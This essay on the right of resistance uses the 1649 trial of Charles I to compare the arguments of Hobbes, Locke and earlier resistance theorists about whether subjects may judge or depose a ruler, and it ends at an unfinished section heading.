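# The unaccountable sovereign and the right of resistance

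## The trial of Charles I and the question of who may judge a ruler

The right of resistance is the right subjects claim to disobey, fight or remove a ruler who has abused power. Philosophers have argued about it mostly within social contract theories, which trace a government's authority to an agreement among the people who live under it. If the people made the ruler, it seems they can also remove him. Thomas Hobbes denied that this follows, John Locke affirmed it, and Immanuel Kant later denied it on other grounds. The question arose most directly in January 1649, when a court at Westminster tried King Charles I of England for treason and had him beheaded. Hobbes and Locke both lived through these events.

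By late 1648 Charles had fought and lost two civil wars against Parliament and was negotiating a settlement with both Houses at Newport, on the Isle of Wight. Many army officers wanted him to answer for the bloodshed. According to the historian Sean Kelsey, the army took the king into custody and purged the House of Commons of the members who supported the treaty. The remaining members drafted an ordinance for a trial, which the House of Lords rejected on 2 January. Two days later the Commons declared that the people of England were sovereign and that the Commons, as the people's representatives, were supreme. On that basis they passed an Act by themselves on 6 January that set up a High Court of Justice and allowed its judges to treat a refusal to plead as a confession. In the Act's opening words, reprinted in *Acts and Ordinances of the Interregnum, 1642-1660* (1911), the Commons already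 called it "notorious" that the king had a "wicked Design" to subvert the nation's laws.

On 20 January the prosecutor, John Cook, presented a charge based on a theory of kingship. *The Charge against the King* describes Charles as a man "trusted with a limited power" to govern by the laws, whose oath and office oblige him to use that power for the people's good. Cook accused him of trying to rule by his own will instead, and of making war on Parliament "and the people therein represented" to that end. The charge then lists places and dates, from Beverley in June 1642, through Nottingham, where the king raised his standard that August, to the battle of Naseby in June 1645. According to Kelsey, an earlier draft covered the whole reign, and the judges sent it back several times until little but the war was left.

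Treason had been a crime against the king, so charging a king with it required an explanation. John Bradshaw, the court's Lord President, gave one a week later. He argued that treason is a breach of trust towards a superior, and that the kingdom is the king's superior because it had placed its trust in him.

Charles laughed when he heard the words "tyrant and traitor", then asked by what lawful authority the court had brought him there. He added that highway robbers also have authority, but of an unlawful kind. He gave no other answer over three sittings. *The Proceedings of the High Court of Iustice*, a record from 1655, has him protesting that "a King cannot be tried by any Superior jurisdiction on Earth". He also wrote out his argument, but the court stopped him from delivering it. In *The King's reasons for declining the jurisdiction of the High Court* he appeals to the Bible, which commands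 obedience to kings, and to English law, under which all prosecutions proceed in the king's name and the Commons had never been a court. His best point is that even if the people of England could commission a court to try their king, nobody had consulted them: "you never asked the question of the tenth man in the kingdom".

Bradshaw at first refused to discuss any of this. He said the king's reasons were "not to be heard against the highest Jurisdiction". When Charles asked to see a jurisdiction that would not hear reason, Bradshaw replied that the Commons of England was one. The judges had agreed on this position in private. They reasoned that the Commons, "from which there was no appeal", had created their court, and that a court could hardly rule on the authority of the body that made it.

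Bradshaw did not give the argument itself until 27 January, after the court had agreed the sentence. He said that the law is above the king, and that the people, as its "Parent or Author", are above the law. The king is greater than any one of his subjects but less than all of them together. King and people have "a Contract and Bargain", with duties on both sides, and if the bond breaks, "farewell sovereignty". Inheriting the crown made no difference, he argued, because even hereditary great offices can be forfeited. Charles had demanded a precedent, and Bradshaw offered the depositions of Edward II and Richard II, although neither of those kings had stood trial. The clerk then read the sentence. Charles asked to speak, but Bradshaw refused. On 30 January, the executioner beheaded him with one blow on a scaffold outside Whitehall.

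Kelsey's account suggests that the trial was mostly a quarrel over jurisdiction. He argues that a majority of the judges hoped to keep the king alive, and he counts between nine and twelve separate invitations to plead. Any plea, even "not guilty", would have recognised the court and with it the supremacy of the Commons, and many of the judges would have settled for that. Not every historian accepts that the judges were so reluctant to kill the king, but Kelsey's reasoning about the value of a plea is hard to fault, and Charles seems to have fully understood what a plea would concede.

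### The problem of the last judge

On the first day Bradshaw told Charles that the judges found their own authority reasonable. Charles answered, "'Tis not my apprehension, nor yours neither, that ought to decide it." If taken seriously, the remark undermines both men's positions, because each was a party to the dispute and wanted the final say in it.

If some person or assembly can judge the ruler, and the ruler must submit, then final authority seems to lie with that judge, and the same question arises about who may judge the judge. If nobody can judge the ruler, the limits on his power cannot be enforced, and his subjects have no protection when he breaks them. Bradshaw and his colleagues faced both problems, because they denied that the king was beyond appeal while claiming that the Commons were.

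The first half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a body that can only dismiss a ruler does not thereby gain the power to make laws, levy taxes or command troops. But the Commons claimed more than that in 1649. Bradshaw called Parliament the highest expounder of the law and its sole maker, and by "Parliament" he now meant only the House of Commons, which the army had purged and was still watching.

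Appealing to the people does not settle who may judge a king. A whole people cannot sit as a court, so somebody has to speak for it, and others can deny that he does. When Bradshaw announced on 27 January that the charge came in the name of the people of England, a "malignant" (royalist) lady called out "not half the people" before the guards silenced her. Appealing to a contract between king and people does not settle the question either, since each party can accuse the other of breaking it. Charles, for example, maintained on the scaffold that Parliament had started the war. Bradshaw stated the problem precisely when he told the king that the difference between them had been "who shall be the Expositors of this Law".

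### The terms of the dispute

Bradshaw's speech contains a small social contract theory, in which the people "at the first" chose their form of government for the sake of justice and gave laws to their governors. Philosophers call the condition before such a choice the *state of nature*, in which people have no common authority to settle their disputes. It need not be a period of history. Philosophers use it to show what people would lack without a government, and so what they could reasonably want from one. The *social contract* is the agreement by which people leave the state of nature.

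Bradshaw described a bargain between a people and its king, which the king could break. But if the people contract only with one another and the ruler promises nothing, he has no bargain to break. Hobbes used this argument against the men who killed the king.

The *sovereign* is the person or assembly with final authority in a state, beyond which there is no legal appeal. Charles and Bradshaw both talked as though England must have one, but they disagreed about which of them was speaking for it.

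The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Revolution* distinguishes three kinds of opposition to a government. *Resistance* can be partial, such as disobeying a single law, openly or in secret, with or without violence. *Rebellion* rejects the government's authority altogether, whether or not the rebels want another government in its place. *Revolution* adds the aim of replacing the government, by force and outside the constitution. Parliament's supporters moved from resistance to revolution within a decade. For years many of them blamed the king's evil counsellors rather than the king, so they could fight his armies while still acknowledging him as king. Their opposition had become a revolution by the spring of 1649, when the House that had tried him announced a "Free State" in *A Declaration of the Parliament of England*.

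Most writers before Hobbes allowed some kinds of opposition and forbade others, depending mainly on who was opposing the ruler. An argument for resistance therefore does not necessarily support revolution.

### Answers before Hobbes

The oldest answer is that subjects owe obedience as a religious duty and that God alone judges kings. Charles relied on it when he quoted Ecclesiastes: "who may say unto him, what dost thou?" In the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey, Augustine and Thomas Aquinas both condemn rebellion and urge obedience to the powers that be. But later theologians cited Aquinas as allowing a private person to kill a usurper, who had seized power without any title, when there was no superior to turn to. The duty of obedience protected lawful kings, including bad ones, but not everyone who held a throne.

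French Protestants developed another answer during the religious wars of the sixteenth century. Their enemies called them monarchomachs, or fighters against monarchs. They wanted to justify armed defence against a persecuting king without inviting every aggrieved subject to take up arms, so they looked to people who already held public office, the "lesser magistrates". The Calvinist theologian Beza, in *The Rights of Magistrates over their Subjects* (1574), made the limits of disobedience depend on a person's "station and calling", public or private. A private subject could refuse to carry out a sinful order, but a magistrate could go further because he had people to protect. François Hotman, another monarchomach, argued that the French constitution rested on an assembly of the nation.

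The most famous of these books, *Vindiciae Contra Tyrannos*, appeared under the pseudonym Stephanus Junius Brutus. Its headings include "Kings are made by the people" and "The whole body of the people is above the king", the same doctrine Bradshaw held some seventy years later. Brutus based it on religion. In *The Second Question* he describes two agreements made at a king's inauguration, one between God and the king and one between God and the people. He argues that kings hold their crowns from God as vassals hold land from a lord, and in *The Covenant Between God and Kings* he concludes that those who break their oath "have lost their kingdom". He discusses whether private men may resist by arms under a separate heading.

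Resistance through magistrates has a practical advantage because officials and assemblies can organise a defence that scattered individuals cannot. But how well it solves the problem of the last judge depends on the magistrates, and in 1649 they were split, with the Lords and the purged members of the Commons opposed to the members who remained.

The Spanish Jesuit Francisco Suárez wrote his main political work, *A Defense of the Catholic and Apostolic Faith* (1613), against a loyalty oath that Charles's father, James I, had imposed on English Catholics. In it, he gave the power to punish crimes to a superior or to "the whole of a perfect community", meaning a self-sufficient political society. This does not support the Stanford Encyclopedia, which groups him with those who thought that only lesser magistrates could try to overthrow a government. *Limited from the Outside* (Durão Barroso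 2024) explains that Suárez held that political power belongs by nature to a perfect community, which then transfers it to a ruler.

Suárez argued that no private person may kill a lawful king as a punishment for tyranny, because only a superior may punish, and because no king would be safe when "vassals readily devise complaints of unjust treatment". He held that a subject may ordinarily defend his own life against the king, even if the king dies as a result, but may not kill to save his property. If the king is attacking the community in order to destroy it, he thought, the community is fighting a just defensive war and any citizen may act on its behalf. No private person may kill a king who governs badly but peacefully. Any member of the community may kill a usurper, provided that there is no superior to appeal to and no gentler way to remove him. Suárez also held that Catholic kings had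 a superior in the pope, who could depose them, and cited Innocent III's deposition of King John of England.

Cook's charge that the king had levied war on his own people comes close to the one case in which Suárez let a community fight its lawful ruler, but it does not quite justify the king's execution on Suárez's terms. By January 1649 the fighting was over, Charles was a prisoner, and the court proposed to punish him, which Suárez held only a superior or the whole community could do. Critics have complained that Suárez set no limits to political power except resistance and tyrannicide. Font (2015) replies in *The core of Francisco Suárez’s doctrine about resistance and tyrannicide* that these were a real and workable form of popular control at the time.

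The boldest answer was that the people may punish a king as they would any other criminal. George Buchanan, a Scottish humanist who had tutored the young James, argued in *De Jure Regni apud Scotos* that the people may both resist tyrants and punish them. At the trial, Bradshaw emphasized Scottish examples and quoted an unnamed Scottish author as saying that the votes that raise up kings may take them down. The idea is certainly Buchanan's. Samuel Rutherford, a Presbyterian minister, had defended armed resistance to Charles in *Lex, Rex* (1644), arguing that a people gives its king power on conditions and can take it back when he breaks them.

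John Milton published *The Tenure of Kings and Magistrates* within two weeks of the execution. He described the power of kings as "only derivative", committed to them in trust by the people, who fundamentally still hold it. He concluded that the people need not wait for tyranny to remove a king, and that a nation that cannot remove its governors for urgent causes has a "ridiculous and painted freedom". In the book's long title, he goes further than Beza or Suárez on who may act, claiming that anyone who has the power may call a tyrant to account and, after due conviction, put him to death if the ordinary magistrate has failed to do so.

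Milton wanted a conviction before punishment, but he did not say who was entitled to pronounce it. His phrase about having the power is awkward, because an army that has won a war has the power to condemn a good king as easily as a bad one. On the last day of the trial Charles had told the court, "I know that you have power enough," but he was asking the judges to show that their power was lawful.

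## Hobbes on why subjects may not punish the sovereign

Thomas Hobbes left England in 1640, before the civil war began, and was living in Paris when Charles I was executed. He published *Leviathan* in 1651. Bradshaw had told Charles that there was a bargain between the king and his people, and that Charles had broken it. Hobbes also believed that government begins with an agreement among the people, but he argued that the ruler is not a party to it.

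Hobbes starts from the state of nature, in which each person may do whatever he judges necessary to stay alive. He uses "right" to mean only a liberty, the absence of any duty to refrain. In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, he concludes that everyone in this condition has a right to everything, "even to one another's body", and that nobody is safe, however strong. People therefore have good reason to give up some of their liberty if others will do the same. They do it by what Hobbes calls a *covenant*, an agreement in which at least one party is trusted to perform later. But promises are weak where nobody can enforce them, so the covenant that ends the state of nature must also create an enforcer.

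In chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, each person says to every other, "I Authorise and give up my Right of Governing my selfe" to a certain man or assembly, on condition that the other does so too. Through this *authorization*, each subject accepts the sovereign's acts as his own. Odzuck (2024) points out in *The puzzle of the sovereign's smile* that Hobbes's earlier political books do not contain this theory.

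### The argument of chapter 18

Hobbes draws the consequences in chapter 18, *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*. His case against punishing the sovereign has nine steps:

1. People create a sovereign by covenanting with one another, and each of them authorizes everything the sovereign will do.
2. The sovereign makes no covenant with them.
3. Only someone who has made a covenant can break it.
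4. Therefore the sovereign cannot break the covenant, and no subject can claim that a breach has freed him from obedience.
5. Every subject, having authorized the sovereign's acts, is the author of those acts.
6. It is unjust to punish another person for one's own acts.
7. Therefore no subject can justly punish the sovereign or put him to death.
8. If the sovereign had made a covenant with his subjects, there would be no judge to decide a dispute about whether he had kept it.
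9. Such a dispute would return to the sword, and people created the sovereign to escape exactly that.

Hobbes argues that the sovereign makes no covenant with the subjects, either as a group or individually. The people could not have made a covenant as a single body, because until they have a sovereign they are only a crowd of individuals. Separate covenants with each individual would be void once the sovereign was in power, since any act that a subject called a breach would be that subject's own act.

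He has a similar reply to Bradshaw's doctrine that a king is greater than any one of his subjects but less than all of them together. If "all together" means every individual, Hobbes says, it means the same as "every one", and the doctrine contradicts itself. If it means the people as one body, then the sovereign represents that body, and its power is his power. He thinks everybody sees this when an assembly rules, since nobody supposes that the people of Rome made a covenant with the Romans and could be deposed for breaking it. People miss the same point about kings, he says, because they hope for a share in the government of an assembly but not in a monarch's. Hobbes calls the covenant with God that Brutus and others had relied on "so evident a lie" that even the people who plead it know better. He holds that only the sovereign, as God's lieutenant, could make such a covenant on their behalf.

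The weak point in Hobbes's argument is authorization. I can appoint an agent to sell my house without becoming the author of everything he does afterwards. Hobbes accepts this in a passage of chapter 16 that Odzuck quotes, where he writes that representatives bind the people they act for "so far-forth as is in their Commission, but no farther". If subjects had given their ruler a limited commission, his acts beyond the limit would not be theirs, and punishing him for those acts would not be punishing him for something they had done. So Hobbes needs a reason why the commission has to be unlimited.

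Hobbes's only good reason is the one in the last two steps, that a limit is useless unless somebody can judge when the ruler has crossed it. Most of the argument depends on there being no such judge, though Hobbes introduces the point with a casual "Besides". *Hobbesian Sovereignty and the Rights of Subjects* (Curran 2019) discusses chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, where Hobbes argues that to set a judge over the sovereign "is to make a new Soveraign", who would need a judge in turn.

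Hobbes's argument against dividing sovereign power fits the 1640s well, when no court stood above both King and Parliament. He blamed the civil war on the belief that the powers of government "were divided between the King, and the Lords, and the House of Commons". The argument is much less convincing as a general law of politics. Many later states have given lawmaking, judging and military command to different bodies and stayed at peace for generations, and their courts settle disputes about the limits of power without having armies of their own. Hobbes could answer that somebody still has the last word in each dispute, which is true, but it need not be the same person or body every time.

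### Iniquity and injustice

Hobbes thought that sovereigns can do wrong. They "may commit iniquity, but not injustice or injury in the proper signification". He uses *injustice* to mean breaking a covenant, and *iniquity* to mean breaking the law of nature, the rules that reason discovers for living in peace. Sovereigns answer to God for keeping that law. In chapter 28, *Of Punishments and Rewards*, he says that a ruler who punishes an innocent subject breaks three of these rules. Such punishment can bring no future good to the commonwealth. It repays with evil the people who gave the ruler his power in return for protection. It also violates equity, the equal distribution of justice.

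His example is the biblical story of David and Uriah. King David slept with Bathsheba, the wife of his soldier Uriah, and she became pregnant. David then ordered Uriah's commander to put him where the fighting was hottest and fall back from him, and Uriah died. In chapter 21, *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, Hobbes says that David wronged God but not Uriah, since Uriah himself had given David the right to do as he liked. He adds that David admitted this when he repented, saying "To thee only have I sinned." Pomona College's *The Liberty of Subjects* (2024), a set of course notes, summarizes the reasoning in two claims: Uriah owned David's acts, and nobody can do himself an injustice. Hobbes applies the same rule to democracies. The Athenians could banish Aristides merely for his reputation for justice, and he had no grounds for complaint against them.

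Most readers will feel that Hobbes is wrong to say David did Uriah no injury, and Hobbes's own formula helps explain why. In chapter 17 subjects authorize what the sovereign does "in those things which concerne the Common Peace and Safetie", but David had Uriah killed to hide an adultery. Hobbes's answer is that the sovereign alone judges what concerns the common peace, so Uriah could not appeal to the limit. This argument again relies on there being no judge over the sovereign. That may show that nobody on earth should try David, but it does not show that Uriah suffered no injury.

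Hobbes expected the complaint that subjects under an unaccountable sovereign must be miserable. He replied that every form of government has some inconvenience, and that the worst of them "is scarce sensible" beside the calamities of civil war or of life without any government. He argued that rulers gain nothing by weakening their subjects, because their own strength depends on their subjects' vigour. In his view, rulers impose heavy burdens mainly because people resist paying for their own defence. He added that the "multiplying glasses" of passion and self-love make every small payment look like a great grievance.

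Hobbes had lived through a civil war and was right to consider the harm it did. But his comparison concerns "the people in general", and a government can keep most people safe while it destroys a few of them. His point about the subjects' vigour also assumes a ruler who needs their strength. As the next section explains, Locke thought an unchecked ruler was more dangerous than the neighbours he was supposed to protect people from.

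### What subjects keep

In chapter 21 Hobbes gives subjects several liberties against the sovereign, although a reader of chapter 18 might expect them to have none. These liberties follow from his argument in chapter 14 about which rights a person can give up. Giving up a right is a voluntary act, and everyone who acts voluntarily aims at some good for himself. Nobody gains by letting another person kill him, so nobody can have meant to give up the right to resist being killed. Hobbes extends this to wounds, chains and imprisonment, partly because a man who sees others come at him with violence cannot tell whether they intend to kill him. A subject can agree to "unless I do so, or so, kill me", but he cannot promise not to resist when others come to kill him. As evidence that everyone accepts this, Hobbes points out that armed men escort criminals to execution, although the criminals have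 consented to the law that condemns them.

Hobbes's reasoning is weaker than his conclusion. People sometimes accept death for a cause or for their children. A promise can also benefit someone on the day they make it, even if keeping it later would be a disaster. A person might do well to promise not to resist punishment if they could not join a peaceful society otherwise. Hobbes has a stronger argument when he says that people will resist punishment no matter what they have promised, so such a promise would be worthless.

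From this he derives the particular liberties in chapter 21. A subject may disobey an order to kill or maim himself, or to go without food, air or medicine. He need not confess to a crime unless he is promised a pardon. In chapter 14 Hobbes also excuses people from accusing a father, wife or benefactor whose ruin would make them miserable, and he gives no credit to what people say under torture. A prisoner of war may become the victor's subject in exchange for his life and freedom. But a prisoner who is kept locked up has promised nothing and may escape "by any means whatsoever".

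Orders to hurt other people are a harder case. Hobbes says the words of the covenant do not by themselves oblige anyone to kill, because letting the sovereign kill me or my neighbour does not commit me to killing my neighbour myself. Whether a subject must carry out a dangerous or dishonourable order depends on the purpose for which people set up the sovereign. He is free to refuse unless refusing would defeat that purpose.

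Hobbes holds that a man whom the sovereign orders to fight may in many cases refuse without injustice, for instance if he sends a capable substitute, though the sovereign may still put him to death for refusing. Hobbes also allows for "naturall timorousnesse", so men who run from battle out of fear act dishonourably but not unjustly. These allowances do not extend to anyone who has enlisted or taken the army's money, or to anyone able to bear arms when the commonwealth needs all such people to survive.

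Hobbes does not say in this passage who decides whether a refusal would defeat the purpose of government. The liberty to refuse is worth little if the sovereign decides, but a great deal if the subject does, because a ruler who wants people killed needs others willing to kill them.

All these liberties protect the person who uses them. Hobbes allows nobody to resist the sovereign in defence of someone else, "guilty, or innocent", because that would take away the sovereign's means of protecting anyone. One condemned man struggling with his guards doesn't threaten the state, but if friends and neighbours could lawfully join in, the sovereign couldn't punish anyone who had people willing to defend him. In chapter 28 Hobbes adds that subjects have committed themselves to helping the sovereign punish others, though never themselves.

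Hobbes then makes an exception that commentators have discussed ever since. It concerns people who have already rebelled unjustly, or committed some other capital crime, and who all expect to die for it. Hobbes says they certainly have the liberty to "joyn together, and assist, and defend one another", since they are only defending their lives. The original rebellion was unjust, but taking up arms afterwards to save themselves is not a new injustice. Each protects the others because his own life depends on them. An offer of pardon removes this justification, because a rebel who can save himself by laying down his arms no longer needs his companions. If he fights on, he is defending other people against the sovereign. On this view, a ruler who threatens every rebel with death gives them all a reason to stick together, and he can remove that reason by offering mercy.

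### Protection and obedience

Subjects owe obedience "as long, and no longer, than the power lasteth" by which the sovereign can protect them. They made a sovereign in order to be safe, and no covenant can take away their right to protect themselves when nobody else can. Once the sovereign can no longer protect them, they may seek protection elsewhere and obey whoever provides it.

This mattered in practice in 1651 because the new republic had required every man of eighteen or over to declare that he would be faithful to a commonwealth without a king or House of Lords. Many royalists had sworn allegiance to Charles and thought the declaration would be a betrayal. According to Pomona College, they had to choose between pledging allegiance to the new government and losing their estates, and Hobbes's doctrine implied that their obligations to the monarchy had dissolved. The king was dead and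 his heir could not protect anyone in England. A royalist under the republic's protection could therefore accept its terms with a clear conscience, but he then became its subject and could no longer rightly plot for the king's son.

Hobbes did not thereby approve of the regicide. He says in chapter 21 that a captured monarch who has not surrendered his sovereignty still has it, and that his subjects must obey the magistrates he had appointed. By that rule, Charles was still sovereign when Bradshaw's court tried him. In chapter 28 Hobbes classes any harm to the sovereign as an act of hostility rather than punishment, because punishment requires the sovereign's authority. He says the same of sentences by judges who lack that authority. By Hobbes's account, then, the regicides committed an act of war against the king, and two years later Englishmen owed obedience to the new government.

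Hobbes held that nobody may begin a rebellion, but that everyone must obey a rebel who has won and can keep order. This combination is awkward, and it offended royalists. Hobbes presumably thought that peace after a civil war required it, since otherwise the losing side would have a duty to fight forever. At the end of *Leviathan* he wrote that his only purpose had been "to set before men's eyes the mutual relation between protection and obedience". In the Latin version of 1668, under the restored monarchy, he cut some of what he had written on this subject and on rebels. Spinoza went further than Hobbes and measured the ruler's right by the ruler's power.

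### The sovereign's right to punish

If subjects keep the right to resist punishment, it is unclear how the sovereign gets a right to punish them. Hobbes raises this difficulty in chapter 28, asking "by what door" the right came in. He says subjects cannot have given it to the sovereign, because nobody can give another person a right to do him violence. But in the state of nature everyone had the right to hurt or kill anyone if he thought it necessary for his own preservation. Only the subjects laid that right down, so the sovereign's right to punish "was not given, but left to him, and to him only".

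Hobbes's contemporary Clarendon objected that nobody can legally take a man's life if that man may lawfully defend it. But the sovereign's right to kill and the subject's right to resist can exist together if both are liberties in Hobbes's sense. Two people may each be free to pick up a coin in the street, although only one will get it. Similarly, the sovereign can try to hang a criminal and the criminal can try to escape without either doing wrong. The Hobbes scholar Howard Warrender called such situations typical of Hobbes's philosophy.

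Schrock (1991), in *The Rights To Punish and Resist Punishment in Hobbes's Leviathan*, thinks this treats the problem far too lightly. Hobbes's state depends on punishment, so if the sovereign cannot acquire a right to punish, the whole theory is threatened. The natural right that Hobbes leaves to the sovereign seems to be the wrong kind. It is a right to save one's own life, and as Pomona College observes, most crime has nothing to do with the sovereign's life. Hobbes also defines punishment as an evil inflicted "by public authority", and a right that everyone had in the state of nature does not make anyone a public authority.

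Petrakis (2019), in *Punishment, Self-Defence, and Madness in Hobbes's Leviathan*, gives a good answer by separating authorizing an act from giving up a right. Subjects authorize the sovereign to use the natural right he already has to hurt them, rather than giving him a new one, and their authorization makes his violence a public act. This fits chapter 18, where Hobbes says that a man killed for trying to depose his sovereign is "author of his own punishment". Petrakis worries that the criminal then has two contradictory wills, one to punish himself and one to resist. But a boxer can agree to let his opponent hit him and remain free to duck without contradicting himself.

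Another of his worries is harder to dismiss. If the right to resist covers imprisonment as well as death, one offence could license a series of others. A thief would be entitled to fight the officers who come to arrest him, and after that he would have more to fear and more reason to fight. Most people will commit some offence, and anyone who foresaw such a conflict with a powerful sovereign might not want to make the covenant. Petrakis proposes to limit the right to death and extreme suffering, so that a convict in a state without execution or torture would have to submit.

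Petrakis's proposal would make the theory safer, and it agrees with Hobbes's remark that a man cannot tell whether his attackers mean to kill him. But Hobbes also says that people give up rights for the sake of a life they will not be "weary of", and years in a cell could make anyone weary of life. Petrakis rightly presents his proposal as a repair to Hobbes's theory.

### Whether self-defence leads to rebellion

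Bishop John Bramhall, who attacked *Leviathan* in Hobbes's lifetime, said it deserved the title "Rebel's Catechism". Jean Hampton gave the charge its best-known modern form in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986). She argued that if subjects may defend themselves and judge when they are in danger, they are in effect deciding whether to go on obeying. The sovereign then holds power only on loan, whatever the terms of the covenant. Hampton describes all of chapter 21 as an explanation of when it is right, meaning prudent, for subjects "to renege on their contract creating the sovereign", in a sentence that Curran quotes.

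Susanne Sreedhar replied in *Hobbes on Resistance* (2010) that Hobbes can allow a fairly wide range of resistance without giving up absolute sovereignty, because a sovereign can have absolute authority without getting absolute obedience. A condemned man who struggles, or a son who refuses to kill his father, does not endanger the state. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she answers Hampton on rebellion by arguing that rebels have to organise, and subjects have given up the other rights they would need for that. On her reading, Hobbes allows rebellion when subjects cannot otherwise preserve themselves, but not for political or ideological reasons, so he could still condemn the parliamentary rebels.

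Sheridan (2011), in *Resisting the Scaffold*, leaves subjects with less, since she thinks the right of self-preservation has "no political teeth at all". On her reading, the criminal on his way to execution is acting from fear and is not disputing the law or the sentence, and Hobbes thinks it would be useless to forbid fear. She notes that when Hobbes lists the diseases of a commonwealth in chapter 29, he attacks the doctrine that private men may judge good and evil, but never mentions self-defence. Wagner (2019), in *Laws Living and Armed*, argues for an unusual restriction, that subjects may act against a sovereign only to protect sovereignty itself, for example if the sovereign tries to give away part of its power.

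Sheridan is right about the ordinary criminal, but she gives motives too much weight. On her reading, a soldier who runs away because he is frightened does nothing unjust, while one who runs because he objects to the war acts unjustly. She cites Hobbes's remark that the duty to carry out dangerous orders depends on "the Intention". But Hobbes means the intention with which people submitted to the sovereign, not the state of mind of the person who refuses. The test is whether the refusal defeats the purpose of government, and a conscientious refusal may defeat it no more than a frightened one does.

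The dispute between Hampton and Sreedhar depends largely on timing. Hampton's argument requires that subjects be free to act against dangers they expect, because a rebellion takes preparation. The right to resist imprisonment seems to help her, since it covers a threat that may only lead to death later. Yet Hobbes explains that right by what a man can tell "when he seeth men proceed against him by violence", which is when an attack has already begun. That supports Sreedhar's view that a subject who merely thinks the government is becoming dangerous has no right to gather arms and allies against it.

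Curran objects that Sreedhar has only well-run states in mind. Hobbes says that sovereigns must provide for the safety of the people, which includes "all other Contentments of life" as well as bare survival. Curran concludes that subjects' duty to obey depends on the sovereign ruling well enough to provide these, and that subjects may resist a government that oppresses them or submit to another leader who will protect them. This goes beyond the text, because Hobbes ends the duty to obey when the sovereign is no longer *able* to protect, and a harsh government may still be able to. He does give rulers a duty to make life comfortable, but they owe it to God. Odzuck suggests, plausibly, that Hobbes called sovereignty mortal partly to warn rulers, who would be wise to give their subjects no reason to rebel, but such a warning gives subjects no right to rebel. Mansell argues in *Hobbesian resistance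 and the law of nature* that none of the recent reappraisals clears Hobbes of the charge of contradiction.

Curran does find a case that restrictive readings handle badly: a government that turns on one group of its own subjects. If it sets out to kill them, each may fight for his life, and surely they may fight together. Hobbes allows this even to rebels who began in the wrong, and says that the guilty may defend their lives just as the innocent may. It hardly matters to these people that the government can still protect everybody else.

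Their neighbours, by contrast, owe the government obedience as long as it protects them, and Hobbes forbids them to take up arms for anyone else. They may refuse to take part in the killing if their refusal does not endanger the commonwealth, but they may not use force to stop it.

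## Locke on why subjects may resist

John Locke wrote most of his *Two Treatises of Government* around 1680, during the Exclusion Crisis, when a party in Parliament led by his patron, Lord Shaftesbury, tried to keep the king's Catholic brother James from inheriting the throne. The attempt failed, and in 1683 Locke went into exile in the Netherlands. That same year the government executed Algernon Sidney, who had made similar arguments. James became king in 1685, and three years later William of Orange, the Dutch ruler who had married James's Protestant daughter, overthrew him with the help of English allies. Locke published his book anonymously at the end of 1689. He wrote in the preface that he hoped "to establish the throne of our great restorer, our present King William", though he had drafted the argument years before the revolution.

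Locke's named target was Sir Robert Filmer, a royalist who had traced the authority of kings to Adam's authority as a father. Filmer died in 1653, but Locke explains in *Second Treatise of Government* that preachers had lately made his doctrine "the current divinity of the times". Locke did not present Hobbes as an opponent, though he seems to have known his work well. Waldmann's *John Locke as a reader of Thomas Hobbes's Leviathan* publishes notes that the journalist Pierre Des Maizeaux made early in the eighteenth century after talking to an acquaintance of Locke's. The acquaintance recalled that Locke as a student almost always had *Leviathan* on his table, and that he later pretended never to have read it.

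Locke's state of nature is less desperate than Hobbes's. Reason already forbids people to harm one another in "life, health, liberty, or possessions", and anyone may punish a person who does. But everyone judges his own case. A man unjust enough to injure his brother is unlikely to condemn himself for it, and victims who want revenge punish too harshly. People set up a government to have an impartial judge. Locke says its purpose is to protect property, by which he means people's lives and liberties as well as their goods.

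Locke also limits what people can hand over to a government. Nobody can give away more power than he has, and nobody has absolute power over his own life, so nobody can give a ruler the right to take it at will. Hobbes had said that David did Uriah no injury because Uriah had authorized whatever David did. On Locke's view, Uriah never had such a power to give. Locke's reason for denying that people have this power is religious, since he thinks they may not destroy themselves because they belong to God, who made them. But he also argues, without relying on theology, that no rational creature would freely submit to someone else for his own harm. Hobbes accepted that but thought even a bad ruler does people less harm than having no ruler, so the two disagree about which danger is worse.

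### Why an absolute ruler is worse than none

Locke argues in chapter 7 of the *Second Treatise* that people are in civil society with one another if they share a judge with authority to settle their disputes, and otherwise are still in the state of nature. An absolute ruler both makes the laws and carries them out, so a subject he injures has no one to appeal to. Locke concludes that such a ruler, whatever his title, is in the state of nature with all his subjects, and that absolute monarchy is not a form of civil government.

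Locke argues that an absolute ruler's subjects are worse off than they would be with no government. In the ordinary state of nature, a man can judge for himself whether someone has wronged him and defend himself as well as he can. The subject of an absolute ruler may do neither, and the person he has to fear is "corrupted with flattery and armed with power". Locke later adds that a man at the mercy of one person who commands 100,000 others is in much more danger than a man at the mercy of 100,000 separate people, because the commander's will is no more likely to be good than anyone else's and his force is 100,000 times greater.

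Hobbes held that the sovereign makes no covenant with the subjects and keeps the natural right that everyone else lays down. Locke asks why anyone would agree to that. People would be putting everyone except one man under laws and leaving him all the liberty of the state of nature, "increased with power, and made licentious ...". Locke says they would have to be so foolish that they guard against polecats and foxes "but are content, nay, think it safety, to be devoured by lions".

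Hobbes had argued that rulers gain nothing by weakening their subjects. Locke answers this well by comparing an absolute ruler to a farmer. Such a ruler does give his subjects laws and judges against one another, but a farmer also stops his working animals from hurting each other, because they "labour and drudge only for his pleasure and advantage". The farmer's interest protects the herd but gives little protection to any one animal he wants to eat, just as King David's need for soldiers did not stop him from having Uriah, one of his soldiers, killed.

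The lions passage does not answer Hobbes's main argument. Locke compares one strong ruler with many weak neighbours, while Hobbes compares a strong ruler with civil war. People caught in a civil war face armies with commanders rather than 100,000 separate men, so they face more than one of Locke's lions. Locke has shown that it would be foolish to create an unchecked ruler if a checked one is available, but he still needs to show that people can check a ruler without starting the war that Hobbes feared.

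Locke's remedy is to place the power of making laws in "collective bodies of men", whose members have to live under the laws they make. But he admits in section 168 that there is no judge on earth between the legislature and the people if the legislature sets out to enslave them. If the lack of a common judge leaves ruler and subject in the state of nature, as he holds, then the subjects of every government are partly in it. The best reply on Locke's behalf is that subjects of an absolute ruler always lack a judge, while people under a limited government can take most of their quarrels with officials to a court and lack a judge only when those at the very top turn on them.

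### When a government dissolves

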